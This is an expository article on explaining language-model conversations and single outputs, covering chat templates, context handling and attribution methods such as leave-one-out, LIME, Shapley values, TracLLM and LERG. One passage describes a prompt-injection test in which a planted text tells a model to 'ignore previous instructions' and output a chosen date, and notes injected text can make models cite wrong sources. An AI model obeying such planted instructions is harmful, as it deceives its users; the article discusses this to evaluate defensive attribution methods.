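# Explaining a conversation with a language model and explaining a single output

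## What a conversation with a language model is, and what it means to explain it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person and a model of this kind take turns writing messages. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it developed to explain models that take one input and return one output, such as a decision on a loan application. A chat only partly fits this pattern, because each reply becomes part of the next input and the person responds before the model writes again.

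### How a single reply comes about

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that sampling makes it unsurprising that ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question.

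Developers can turn off most of this chance by lowering a setting called temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable token. Even then, commercial services return varying replies to identical prompts, and Thinking Machines traces the variation mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round numbers as they add them, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the program takes, and the rest of the reply continues from a different word.

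*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review of 63 articles, argues that variability in a model's outputs undermines the traditional idea of a "why" for one particular output, and concludes that explanations should account for the range of outputs the model could plausibly produce. This conclusion is probably too strong. Someone can sensibly ask why a certain date had a probability of 90 per cent at a certain point in a reply, and the answer concerns that reply alone, even if nothing interesting explains which option was then randomly drawn. It would still be a mistake to treat the recorded reply as the only one that could have occurred.

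### What the model receives at each turn

In an invented conversation about a rented flat, the user writes (U1), "My notice period is two months and today is 10 May. When can I leave my flat?" The assistant replies (A1), "Notice counts from the first of next month, so 31 July." The user answers (U2), "Then I'll book the movers for 31 July. Please write to my landlord." The assistant then writes a letter giving that date (A2). The user never mentioned the terms of the lease or the country, so the rule in A1 is an assumption. If notice counted from the day itself, it would end on 10 July. The rule may be right for this flat, but both the booking and the letter depend on it.

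Each of these messages is a turn, or one contribution by one party. The party may be the user, the assistant, the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) or a tool (a program the model can call, such as a web search). A user turn and the assistant turn that answers it form an exchange, and the transcript is the recorded sequence of turns. Usage varies. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on extended interactions with language models, calls a single contribution an utterance and counts a query and its response together as one turn. By that count, the flat conversation has two turns instead of four.

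The model receives all of this structure in the same sequence of tokens as the text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, as every model of its type does. A template joins the list of messages into one sequence and inserts special marker tokens that show where each message starts and who wrote it. The final marker typically opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. If a developer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

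The model also has to receive the transcript again each time. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole history with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". When the user in the example sends U2, the model therefore receives U1, A1 and U2 as one sequence and generates the letter as its continuation. The model's earlier "31 July" is now input, like the user's "10 May", and only a marker distinguishes the model's text from the user's.

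The assistant marker doesn't prove that the model wrote the text under it, because Anthropic lets developers write earlier assistant turns themselves. If a developer had typed A1 by hand, the model would still have continued from it. An explanation that starts from "the model had already told the user that notice counts from the first" is therefore partly a claim about where the text came from, which the transcript alone cannot confirm.

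Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the program sends only the new message. This mainly changes who keeps the transcript. When a developer chains responses this way, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

The input a model receives usually includes material the person doesn't see on the screen and omits some that they do. The context window is the text available to a model while it generates a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives its size as one million tokens for most of the company's current models. The window has to hold the system prompt (instructions that apply from the start of the chat and that users often never see), tool definitions and results, and any images or documents. On several recent Claude models, a developer can add another system instruction halfway through the chat. Many models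 also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the input by default, while the interface removes it for older ones. OpenAI returns such reasoning to developers in encrypted form, to send back with the next request, so even the person who runs the application may be unable to read part of the input.

Earlier text can also be missing from the model's input. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces may drop the oldest turns as new ones come in. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes another method, which replaces older turns with a summary written by the model. Developers can also have the server remove material just before the prompt reaches the model while, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*, their own program keeps the full, unmodified history. Suppose the flat conversation had run on for hours between A1 and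 the request for a letter, and a summary had reduced its opening to "the user is moving out on 31 July". The model would write the letter with the date but no rule in its input. Somebody who explained the letter from the saved transcript might well point to the sentence about the first of next month, even though that sentence was not in the model's input when it wrote the letter.

The opposite error is to assume that everything in the context window affected the reply. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills up, which is known as context rot. A sentence in the input may have influenced the reply, but finding out whether it did requires a test on the model.

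Li and colleagues write a conversation as a trajectory τ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₙ, rₙ), in which each q is a query and each r a response. The history at step t is hₜ = (q₁, r₁, …, qₜ). The model is a rule π(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ), applied once per exchange, that gives the probability of each possible response, given the history and any extra material zₜ, such as retrieved documents or stored memory. For interactive settings, they add a second probability, P(qₜ₊₁ | hₜ, rₜ), for the next query given the history and the model's latest response. In the example, this is the probability that this user, having read A1, would reply by booking movers. If A1 had asked what the lease says, U2 would presumably have been different. This second distribution depends on the user and lies outside the model's parameters, so inspecting the model will not reveal it.

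Many tests of chat models avoid the second distribution by fixing the transcript in advance. The tester supplies a history and scores the next reply, which doesn't affect any later message. Li and colleagues call these tests static, and call a test interactive if the model's choice changes what it receives afterwards. A recorded chat comes from an interactive setting, but the saved file looks the same as a static transcript.

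### What there is to explain

An explanation here is an account that helps a person understand why or how an AI system came to behave as it did. What it accounts for is its target. In the flat conversation, the target might be as small as the "31" in A1. It could also be the statement that notice counts from the first of the month, the whole letter, the change from a question about dates in U1 to a firm plan in U2, or the outcome, in which the user has booked movers for a day that may be wrong. A request to "explain this chat" doesn't specify which target the person has in mind, and evidence that explains one may be useless for explaining another.

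Someone who sets out to explain a reply must still choose how much of it to explain. In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, a survey of explanation methods for generative systems, Schneider (2024) points out that a classifier's label is a single decision, while a generated text contains many. One can ask about a single attribute of the text, such as its tone or its inclusion of some fact, or about all attributes at once, though explaining them all is close to hopeless for all but the shortest letters.

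Explanations also differ in how many cases they cover. A local explanation covers one case, such as why the model produced this rule in answer to this question. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as whether it tends to fill in missing legal rules when it could ask for them. Inferring one from the other is risky. The rule in A1 could be an unusual output from a model that usually asks, and a strong general tendency does not prove that the tendency produced this particular answer. Repetition within a conversation is also weak evidence of a general tendency. If the chat went on and the model repeated 31 July in ten further replies, those replies would not be ten independent observations, because the model would have generated each one from a transcript that already contained the date.

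Explanations can be judged by their faithfulness, which Schneider defines as the degree to which they precisely reflect the model's reasoning process, and their plausibility, the degree to which their audience finds them understandable and compelling. Suppose the user asks where 31 July came from, and the model replies that landlords generally count notice from the start of a month. This explanation is plausible and may well satisfy the user, but it could still be unfaithful if the model actually produced the date because of, say, a habit from training of ending tenancies on the last day of a month. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they need evidence from the model to assess faithfulness. A convincing explanation doesn't provide that evidence and, if anything, makes people less likely to look for it. Schneider concedes that explanations of such complex models must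 leave out detail for people to follow them in reasonable time, so in practice faithfulness is a matter of degree.

### A single input-output relation and an entire interaction

The distinction most relevant to conversations is what Schneider calls interaction scope, which separates two goals. The first is to explain a single input-output relation. This is the classical task, in which a system returns one output for one input and the aim is to understand either that instance or how the model generally gets from inputs to outputs. The second is to explain the entire interaction, in which both sides produce several rounds of output and each round depends on what came before.

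Schneider divides the second goal in two. One part is the dynamics, or how the whole sequence of inputs and outputs unfolded. In the flat conversation, explaining the dynamics would mean showing how an unsupported rule turned into a date on which the user then acted. The other part is the outcome. This can be an artefact such as the letter, and the question is then why it turned out as it did. But he also counts it as an outcome when a user gets an unsatisfactory result or abandons the task early. If the user reads A1, doubts it, closes the window and telephones the landlord, the event to explain is something a person did after the model generated its last token. Methods that score the words of an input by their contribution to an output cannot be applied to this event, because there is no further output.

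Schneider lists technical influences on an interaction (the model's behaviour, delays and the design of the interface) and non-technical ones such as people's attitudes and an organisation's policies. He proposes that explainability research concentrate on how the model's behaviour affects the interaction and leave the rest to other disciplines. This division of labour is reasonable but hard to keep to in a given case. For example, we need to know something about the user before we can say that they left because of the content of A1 and not because the reply took a minute to appear.

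His example of the second goal is an earlier study he co-authored of price negotiations between people and a language model. Participants asked the model which criteria it used for its decisions, then systematically exploited the answers to get a better deal. An explanation of the final price would miss the main point if it left out this disclosure or how the participants used it. The researchers arrived at their explanation by studying the interactions manually and qualitatively, as social scientists commonly do. The example shows that the goal makes sense and that people can sometimes reach it, but it gives little idea of how to do the same for a million chats.

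The boundary between the two goals is also less sharp for chats than the taxonomy suggests. The transcript is part of the input at every turn, so an explanation of A2 as a single output can already draw on U1, A1 and U2. People disagree about how much of the second goal remains once every reply has been explained this way.

### Explaining by means of a conversation

Research on conversational explanation sounds similar but has a different aim, which is to use dialogue to help people understand some other prediction. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who used explanation tools in their work. All but one wanted to be able to hold a dialogue about an explanation instead of receiving it once and for all. Their resulting proposal includes an imagined exchange about a model that predicts lung cancer.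 A user asks why the model rated a group of 15 women over 65 as high risk. The system answers that smoking counted most and that living in a large city also played a part. The user is surprised about the city, and the system reports that changing that feature alone would reverse the prediction for 4 of the women.

The target of explanation in this example is a set of predictions that existed before the conversation began, and the conversation does not change them. Schneider observes that explanation research on interactive systems has mostly been of this kind. It helps people explore a decision and seldom explains how a sequence of inputs and outputs came about.

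Explaining through dialogue adds a layer between the person and the explanation, and that layer can misreport the explanation. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this layer from a language model that picks one of eleven functions, has existing explanation software carry it out, and puts the result into words. In a study with 30 participants, people completed their tasks more accurately and in fewer turns when this layer replaced the dialogue component of an older system. In a separate check on 71 questions about two prediction tasks, the answers preserved the software's output 93.6 per cent of the time for one task and 91.5 per cent for the other. Nguyen and colleagues state that these figures do not measure whether the software's explanations are faithful to the model that made the predictions. If those explanations are wrong, the dialogue can still relay them accurately.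 Someone could replace the lung-cancer predictions with the conversation about the flat and ask such a system how the user ended up with 31 July, but the software behind the dialogue would then need a method for explaining conversations, which the dialogue layer does not provide.

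## Explaining a single output

Attribution methods score the parts of an input by how much each contributed to an output. Using one requires choosing four things: the input x, which stays fixed; the output y; a number that measures y; and a comparison input, in which some part of x is missing or different. For the letter in the flat conversation, x is U1, A1, U2 and y is the date in A2. The number can be the probability that the letter gives 31 July, and the comparison can be the same transcript without A1. The question "Why does the letter say 31 July?" then has a numerical answer, which is how far that probability falls when A1 is removed.

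That answer depends on how we remove A1. If we delete it, U2's opening, "Then I'll book the movers", directly follows the user's own question. Real chats rarely look like this, so the output may change because of the odd format as well as the missing date. We could instead replace A1 with a neutral reply or with a mask, a token that stands for missing text. Each replacement defines a slightly different question and can produce a different score.

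### Four ways to score an input

Suppose we divide the input into n units, which may be words, sentences or whole turns. Let N be the set of all units, and let v(S) be the probability of the output when the model receives only the units in a subset S of N.

Leave-one-out deletion removes one unit at a time. The score of unit i is sᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the fall in probability when only that unit is missing. Computing all n scores takes n + 1 runs of the model.

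LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many random combinations of units and fits a simpler model, known as a surrogate, to the results. Each altered input becomes a list e of ones and zeros, with eᵢ = 1 if unit i is still there. LIME then looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ π(e) · [v(e) − (b + w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ)]² + λR(w),

where the sum runs over the altered inputs, π(e) gives more influence to those that resemble the original, and R(w) penalises complicated surrogates. The weight wᵢ serves as the score of unit i.

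The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Here the units are the players and the probability of the output is the prize. The score of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that leaves out i. This is easier to understand as a procedure. We start from an input without any of the units, add them one by one in a random order, and record how much the probability rises when unit i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. The scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference that all the units make together. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ versions of the input, which for 20 units is already more than a million, so in practice people sample some of the orders.

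Gradient methods score passages without removing any text from the input. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the probability of the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that scores a passage by summing the absolute gradients over all its tokens. This takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's parameters, and Wang and colleagues found the gradients too noisy to work well on long inputs.

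### When two turns carry the same date

The methods can disagree sharply, and chats are full of the situation that makes them disagree, because people and models repeat each other. Suppose U1 is always present, and we measure how probable "31 July" is in the letter with and without A1, and with and without the date in U2. The probability is 0.05 with neither, 0.85 with either one alone and 0.95 with both. (These figures are invented, like the conversation.)

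Leave-one-out gives A1 and the date in U2 the same score, 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.90. Either one is enough to keep the probability high, so deleting them one at a time makes both seem unimportant.

The Shapley value averages A1's gain over the two possible orders. If A1 comes first, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.85, a gain of 0.80. If A1 comes second, it rises from 0.85 to 0.95, a gain of 0.10. The average is 0.45. The date in U2 also gets 0.45, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.90.

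A LIME-style surrogate that gives all four versions equal influence and has no penalty also gives weights of 0.45. (With more than two units, the two methods can differ.) But its constant is 0.225, so it predicts an impossible probability of 1.125 for the full transcript. A sum of separate contributions cannot describe two turns that duplicate each other, and this is visible only if somebody checks the fit. Gradient methods tend to share the weakness of leave-one-out because they measure small changes around the full transcript. If the probability varied smoothly between the four values, in proportion to how much of each date was present, its slope with respect to A1 would be only 0.10 with both dates present.

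Wang and colleagues give another example of redundancy, this one involving an attack. A model receives a question about when a television series will return, along with two texts. One is a genuine announcement of the date, and the other is a planted instruction to ignore previous instructions and output that same date. Leave-one-out gives both texts a low score, so an investigator looking for the planted one could miss it.

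The Shapley value loses information too. In another of their examples, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the output is that Alice is taller than Charlie. Suppose the probability of this output is 0.95 with both texts and 0.05 otherwise. The Shapley value of each text is again 0.45, as in the flat conversation, but fixing the output is different in the two cases. Removing either text is enough to stop the conclusion about Alice, whereas removing A1 alone leaves the letter almost unchanged. Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases, with a score of 0.90 in the Alice example and 0.10 in the flat conversation. It is therefore worth computing both scores, and a large gap between them is informative.

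*TracLLM* introduces a method of the same name, which differs from the ordinary Shapley value by averaging only the largest rises for each text, for example the top 20 per cent. The idea is that a text often helps only when certain other texts are present, so averaging over every combination lowers its score. If we kept only the larger of the two rises in the flat conversation, A1 and the date in U2 would each score 0.80. This helps identify texts that may have influenced the output, but the scores now add up to 1.60, so we can't read them as shares of the effect.

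These scores treat U2 as a separate source, so they don't reflect that the user took the date from A1. Only recursive attribution, which also explains the sources themselves, connects U2 to A1.

### Turning a text into a number

A classifier that rejects a loan application gives a probability for "reject", and an attribution method can measure how each input affected that probability. A language model writing a letter to the applicant could produce a vast number of different versions, many equally acceptable, and the probability of any particular one is tiny. Anyone explaining the letter therefore has to decide which aspect of the text to turn into a number.

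Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the term scalarizer for a function that does this. Their framework, MExGen, offers several. When the model's probabilities are available, it can take the original output y, with ℓ tokens, and compute how probable each of those tokens would have been under an altered input x̃:

S(x̃) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x̃).

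Companies often provide only the text their models generate. In that case, MExGen generates a new output from the altered input and measures how similar it is to the original output. One scalarizer compares embeddings of the two texts, another computes a similarity score called BERTScore, and a third estimates whether one text logically implies the other.

A scalarizer can hide a change in the part of the output the user cares about. Say the letter has 150 tokens and the date counts as one of them. If an altered input cuts the probability of "31 July" from 0.95 to 0.05, the log probability of that token falls by about 2.9. Averaged over the letter, the drop is about 0.02, which small changes in the greeting could easily exceed. Similarity measures have the same problem, because a letter that names 10 July is almost the same as one that names 31 July. Someone who wants to explain the date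 should therefore score the date alone.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the choice of scalarizer measurably affected their explanations of summaries and answers from three language models that are small by current standards. Scores based on the model's own probabilities were the most robust across different evaluation methods, and they recommend using these probabilities where possible. However, when they surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, significantly more of them thought that the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced its summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having access only to the text may sometimes be no disadvantage. The survey only weakly supports this because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, it measured plausibility and not faithfulness.

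Some questions are easier to answer if we name an alternative. "Why 31 July and not 10 July?" is a contrastive question, and we can express it by scoring the difference between two log probabilities:

S(x̃) = log p(31 July | x̃) − log p(10 July | x̃).

The request "Please write to my landlord" makes the model more likely to write a date, so it may score highly when the target is "31 July". If it raises the probability of both dates in the same proportion, it doesn't affect the contrastive score. The sentence in A1 about the first of next month should still affect that score, because it favours one date over the other. The contrastive score is usually closer to what the user wants to know. It requires the probability of a date that the model didn't write, which we can get by supplying that date as the continuation, if the model's operator gives access to probabilities. The score also depends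 on which alternative date we choose. If the question were "why 31 July and not 31 August?", the user's "two months" would probably matter more.

### Long inputs

A transcript can contain thousands of sentences, and scoring every word would take too many runs of the model. MExGen therefore scores coarse units such as sentences first, then divides only the high-scoring ones into phrases or words. For a chat, the natural starting unit would be the turn. People in the survey showed no significant preference between these mixed-unit scores and plain sentence scores, so the main benefit seems to be that the method needs fewer runs than scoring every word.

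MExGen also limits how many combinations it tries. C-LIME, its version of LIME, uses a number of altered inputs proportional to the number of units (ten times as many, for example) and alters only a few units in each. L-SHAP, its version of the Shapley value, tests a unit only in combination with its neighbours. These shortcuts are sensible for a news article, but they can bring back the redundancy problem. If C-LIME altered only one unit at a time in the flat conversation, its scores would fall from 0.45 to 0.10. L-SHAP has a similar problem when the user repeats the assistant's date much later in the chat, outside the neighbourhood. The repetition is then present in every test of the original, so the original looks unimportant.

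Wang and colleagues instead score texts in groups. To find the five most important of 200 texts, their method divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the best five groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until each remaining group holds a single text, which takes about six rounds.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps LIME's random deletions. According to Wang and colleagues, it is a version of LIME that counts every altered input equally, however many units are missing. It typically fits the surrogate with Lasso, which uses the penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). This penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of sentences, which suits a long document where only a few sentences matter. A sentence with zero weight may still have influenced the output, because a stronger penalty produces more zeros from the same data.

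AT2 (2025) tries to avoid running new deletions for every output by using attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens while it processes a later one. A model has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. AT2 learns how to combine the heads to predict the effect of a deletion, using examples in which parts of the input were actually deleted. Roughly, the score of unit i is Σ θₕaₕᵢ, where aₕᵢ is the attention that head h gives to the unit while the model writes the output, and θₕ is the learned importance of that head. Once the θₕ are known, a new output needs no deletions. But even a perfect prediction of the effect of deleting A1 alone would still be 0.10.

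*TokenShapley*, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), computes exact Shapley values quickly by calculating them for a voting procedure instead of the language model itself. The procedure stores each token of the context with a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding words are most similar to its own, and takes a vote among them on what the token should be. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11 to 23 per cent over earlier methods on two tests of token-level attribution.

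However, those values explain the vote, not the language model's own probability. A context token can gain positive credit only if it is identical to the token in the response. This works well for finding where a model may have copied a name or number from. It would fail on the "31" in A1, which the model had to work out from "10 May" and "two months", because neither phrase contains a 31.

### Attribution applied to dialogue

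All of these methods can take a whole transcript as one long input. This is flat attribution, which treats the turns as so many pieces of text. An early attempt at explaining replies in dialogue, LERG, goes back to the 2021 NeurIPS conference, before ChatGPT. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, wanted to know which words in a message affected which words in the reply. They adapted LIME and the Shapley value to give every such pair a score. In the Shapley version, the score of message word i for reply word j is

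Φᵢⱼ = E[log P(yⱼ | x̃ ∪ {xᵢ}, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − log P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)],

the average change in the log probability of the reply word when the message word joins a random selection x̃ of the others. They used changes in certainty because some reply words are highly probable whatever the message, and a raw probability could make these look important.

Tuan and colleagues tested the scores on two small models that they had trained further on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Both tests rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. The necessity test removes the highest-scoring words from the message and computes how much the perplexity of the reply rises:

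PPLC = exp{(1/m)[Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − Σ log P(yⱼ | x_R, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)]},

where x_R is what remains of the message and m is the length of the reply. The sufficiency test keeps only the highest-scoring words, x_A, and computes the perplexity itself:

PPL = exp[−(1/m) Σ log P(yⱼ | x_A, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)].

The Shapley version of LERG beat a simplified ordinary Shapley value by 12.8 per cent on necessity and 5.1 per cent on sufficiency, and the LIME version beat ordinary LIME by 2.2 and 3.4 per cent. The words the Shapley version selected even gave lower perplexity than the full message. Tuan and colleagues take this as a sign that LERG avoids words that only add uncertainty. But it also means that a selection can pass the sufficiency test by being a better input than the full message, even though it leaves out distracting words that may have influenced the original output.

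In a further test, people saw only the 20 per cent of words in a message that a method ranked highest, and had to pick the right reply from four. They succeeded 56 per cent of the time with the Shapley version of LERG, 46 per cent with LIME and 35 per cent with attention. Attention did no better than a random selection of words, which gave 36 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

Tuan and colleagues computed all these scores for human-written replies, to avoid the errors that build up when a model generates its own text. LERG therefore explains what makes a human reply more or less probable to the model, which might never have given that reply itself. To explain why a chatbot wrote a particular letter, one has to replace the human reply with the model's own. The formulas allow this, but the published results don't cover it.

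A more recent study, *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), applied attribution to conversations in which the model had written the earlier answers itself. The study compiled 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, and put one to four preparatory questions before each. The models answered every question in order, but only the last answer was scored. Of 13 models, 12 scored lower on factual accuracy than when they received the final question alone, and the drop was statistically significant for nine.

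To find out how models used the earlier exchanges, Chen and colleagues combined attention with gradients. The score of token j is

Iⱼ = (1/Z) Σ Aₜⱼ · sign(Gₜⱼ),

summed over all layers, heads and relevant answer tokens t. Aₜⱼ is the attention from answer token t to token j, Gₜⱼ measures whether more of that attention would make the answer more or less probable, and Z is the number of terms. They restricted the sum to the parts of the answer that stated useful facts and averaged the scores over the whole history. The average was −0.0025 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.0029 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concluded that the history acted like noise on the helpful parts of the answer.

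The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. The formula keeps the direction of each gradient but discards its size, so a trivial effect counts as much as a decisive one if the attention is equal. The attention from one answer token adds up to at most 1, so the average over a history of n tokens must lie between −1/n and 1/n. A value of −0.0025 is close to the limit for a history of 400 tokens but only a quarter of the limit for one of 100. We also cannot tell from a single average whether the whole history did slight harm or a few errors did a lot of harm while other parts helped.

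Other experiments in the same paper favour the second reading. For 100 finance questions, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that people had written and checked against evidence. Qwen-2.5-7B did better with this history than with its own or with none. They also altered the exchange preceding 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well without any history. Correct but unrelated material did the least damage, unrelated errors did more, and errors related to the question did the most. History can help or harm, depending on its content. These experiments provide better evidence than the attribution scores because the researchers changed the history and observed what the model then wrote.

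When Chen and colleagues pasted the earlier exchanges and the final question into one long prompt, the answers became more factual than even those to the question alone, but they also contained more hallucinations, or false statements. The pasting removed only the division into turns. Any flat attribution method that deletes turns or joins them together can therefore change the model's behaviour, even when it preserves the words.

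### How well the scores pass their tests

Researchers have no list of the true causes of a model's output to check an explanation against, so they mostly test whether its scores agree with what happens when they change the input. In a deletion test, which extends LERG's necessity test, they remove the highest-scoring units first and record how quickly the output changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran one on five combinations of model and dataset, removing up to 20 per cent of the tokens. C-LIME came first or joint first on four. Leave-one-out was often close. On a question-answering dataset it scored 59.9, the same as L-SHAP and just below C-LIME's 61.2. It fell further behind with Flan-UL2, the largest of the three models, where it scored 18.4 against 21.3 on one set of news articles and 28.3 against 31.7 on another.

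Deletion tests are somewhat circular, since most of these methods get their scores from deletions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a method generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the method. Deletion tests can also miss wrong scores when parts of the input are redundant. In the flat conversation, removing one date lowers the probability by only 0.10, and removing the second lowers it by a further 0.80. Any method that ranks the two dates above everything else will pass, even if its scores are badly wrong.

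Predicting the output is a more demanding test. If an explanation gives each unit a separate score, it implies that deleting any combination of units should lower the probability by the sum of their scores. Xiao and colleagues mention a measure of such predictions, the linear data modeling score, which reflects how well attribution scores predict the effect of leaving out a random subset of sources.

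| | Fall in probability if one date goes | Fall in probability if both go |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Predicted from leave-one-out scores | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Predicted from Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Each method gets one column right. No pair of fixed scores could get both right, because 0.10 and 0.10 do not add up to 0.90. Both methods still put the cases in the correct order, so they would get a perfect score on a test that compared only rankings. The size of the predicted effects matters to anyone who plans to act on an explanation, for example by correcting one turn in the hope that the letter changes.

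Another approach is to plant a cause and see whether a method finds it. Wang and colleagues tested *TracLLM* on six language models and 13 kinds of attack, in which someone inserts text to make a model produce a particular output. In one of these tests, the method found 89 per cent of the malicious texts. It beat six rival methods, and Wang and colleagues describe the performance of ContextCite and of gradients on long inputs as suboptimal. They also found that when they asked a language model to cite its own sources, inserted instructions could make it cite the wrong ones. Planted causes avoid the circularity of deletion tests, but they may be easier to find than ordinary causes. An attacker's text is meant to force one output, while the rule about notice in A1 was one plausible sentence among others.

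The results on conversations are less encouraging. *Tokengeist* (2026) looks for the earlier turns that passed on a false statement in conversations where models also call tools. Its recursive tracing beat AT2 and plain attention by 40 to 50 points on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right turns and penalises naming wrong ones. As with *TracLLM* and *TokenShapley*, the figures come from the developers of the winning method. The gap probably also reflects a difference in what the methods look for. AT2 estimates how much the output would change if a piece of text were removed, and the turn that introduced an error may score low on that measure once later turns have repeated it.

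## Whether explaining every reply explains the conversation

Flat attribution explains a conversation one reply at a time. It is tempting to think that nothing more is needed, since the transcript behind each reply already holds everything that both sides wrote before it. As an argument, the view goes like this:

1. Each reply depends only on the transcript and the settings, such as the choice of model and the temperature.
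2. We can therefore explain each reply from its transcript.
3. A conversation is nothing but its turns.

So if we explain each reply, we have explained the conversation.

If explaining every reply explains the conversation, then explaining conversations requires no new methods, only more computing time. That conclusion holds only in a weaker form, which relies on evidence that single-output methods don't collect.

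### The probability of a whole conversation

In the notation of Li and colleagues, q is a user's query, r a response, h the history and z any extra material in the input. If we take the extra material as given, the probability of a whole conversation is

P(τ) = P(q₁) π(r₁ | h₁, z₁) · P(q₂ | h₁, r₁) π(r₂ | h₂, z₂) · … · P(qₙ | hₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁) π(rₙ | hₙ, zₙ).

In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) write the same kind of product of probabilities for a user and a conversational agent. For the conversation about the flat, it has four factors: P(U1), π(A1 | U1), P(U2 | U1, A1) and π(A2 | U1, A1, U2). Single-output explanation covers the two π factors, which are the probabilities of the model's replies. It doesn't explain why the user asked this question or why they responded to A1 by booking movers.

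Invented numbers show why the missing factors matter. Suppose the model states its rule about notice with probability 0.6 and otherwise asks what the lease says. This user books movers for 31 July with probability 0.7 after reading the rule and 0.05 after reading the question, so the overall probability of the booking is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. If the developer made the model always ask, that probability would drop to 0.05. Suppose a more cautious user books with probability 0.1 after the rule and 0.05 after the question. The overall probability is then 0.08, and the same change to the model lowers it only to 0.05. A perfect explanation of A1 accounts for the 0.6 and is identical for both users, even though A1 affects the first user's booking far more.

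The 0.05 raises another problem because it describes the user's reaction to a question that wasn't in the conversation. A recorded conversation gives us each factor at only one history. To find out what would have happened if A1 had been different, we need the model's and the user's probabilities at histories that never occurred.

### What the transcript leaves out

Premise 1, that each reply depends only on the transcript and the settings, fails if "transcript" means the chat a person can scroll through. Software can shorten the history, and the result may be unreadable. For example, OpenAI's servers can replace the older part of a long history with an encrypted item, which the company calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

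Memory makes it unclear where a conversation begins. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes a stored conversation that a program can reopen in other sessions and on other devices, so a reply on Tuesday may depend on a message from the week before. The guide also mentions a setting that returns the available reasoning from earlier turns to the input, while OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which that reasoning is gone by the next step. The model can therefore receive different inputs in two chats that look the same on the screen.

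A fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows how much this hidden text can matter. The program normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model can later refer to its reasons for an edit. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made a change on 26 March 2026 that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it at every turn for the rest of the session. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. The missing reasoning caused these problems, but flat attribution of one of the odd replies would have scored only the text still in the history.

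Anthropic also changed settings that spring. It lowered the default amount of reasoning for a month, and for four days it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. In one evaluation, that instruction and others like it lowered two models' scores by 3 per cent. Premise 1 covers such changes because it includes settings, but anyone explaining a reply has to know which settings applied when it was produced.

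Even the model can change during a chat, for example when a router (a program that picks a model for each request) sends the next message to a different one. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* explains that the interface drops the earlier model's reasoning if the new model can't read it. Strictly speaking, π in the product above should then have a separate index for each reply.

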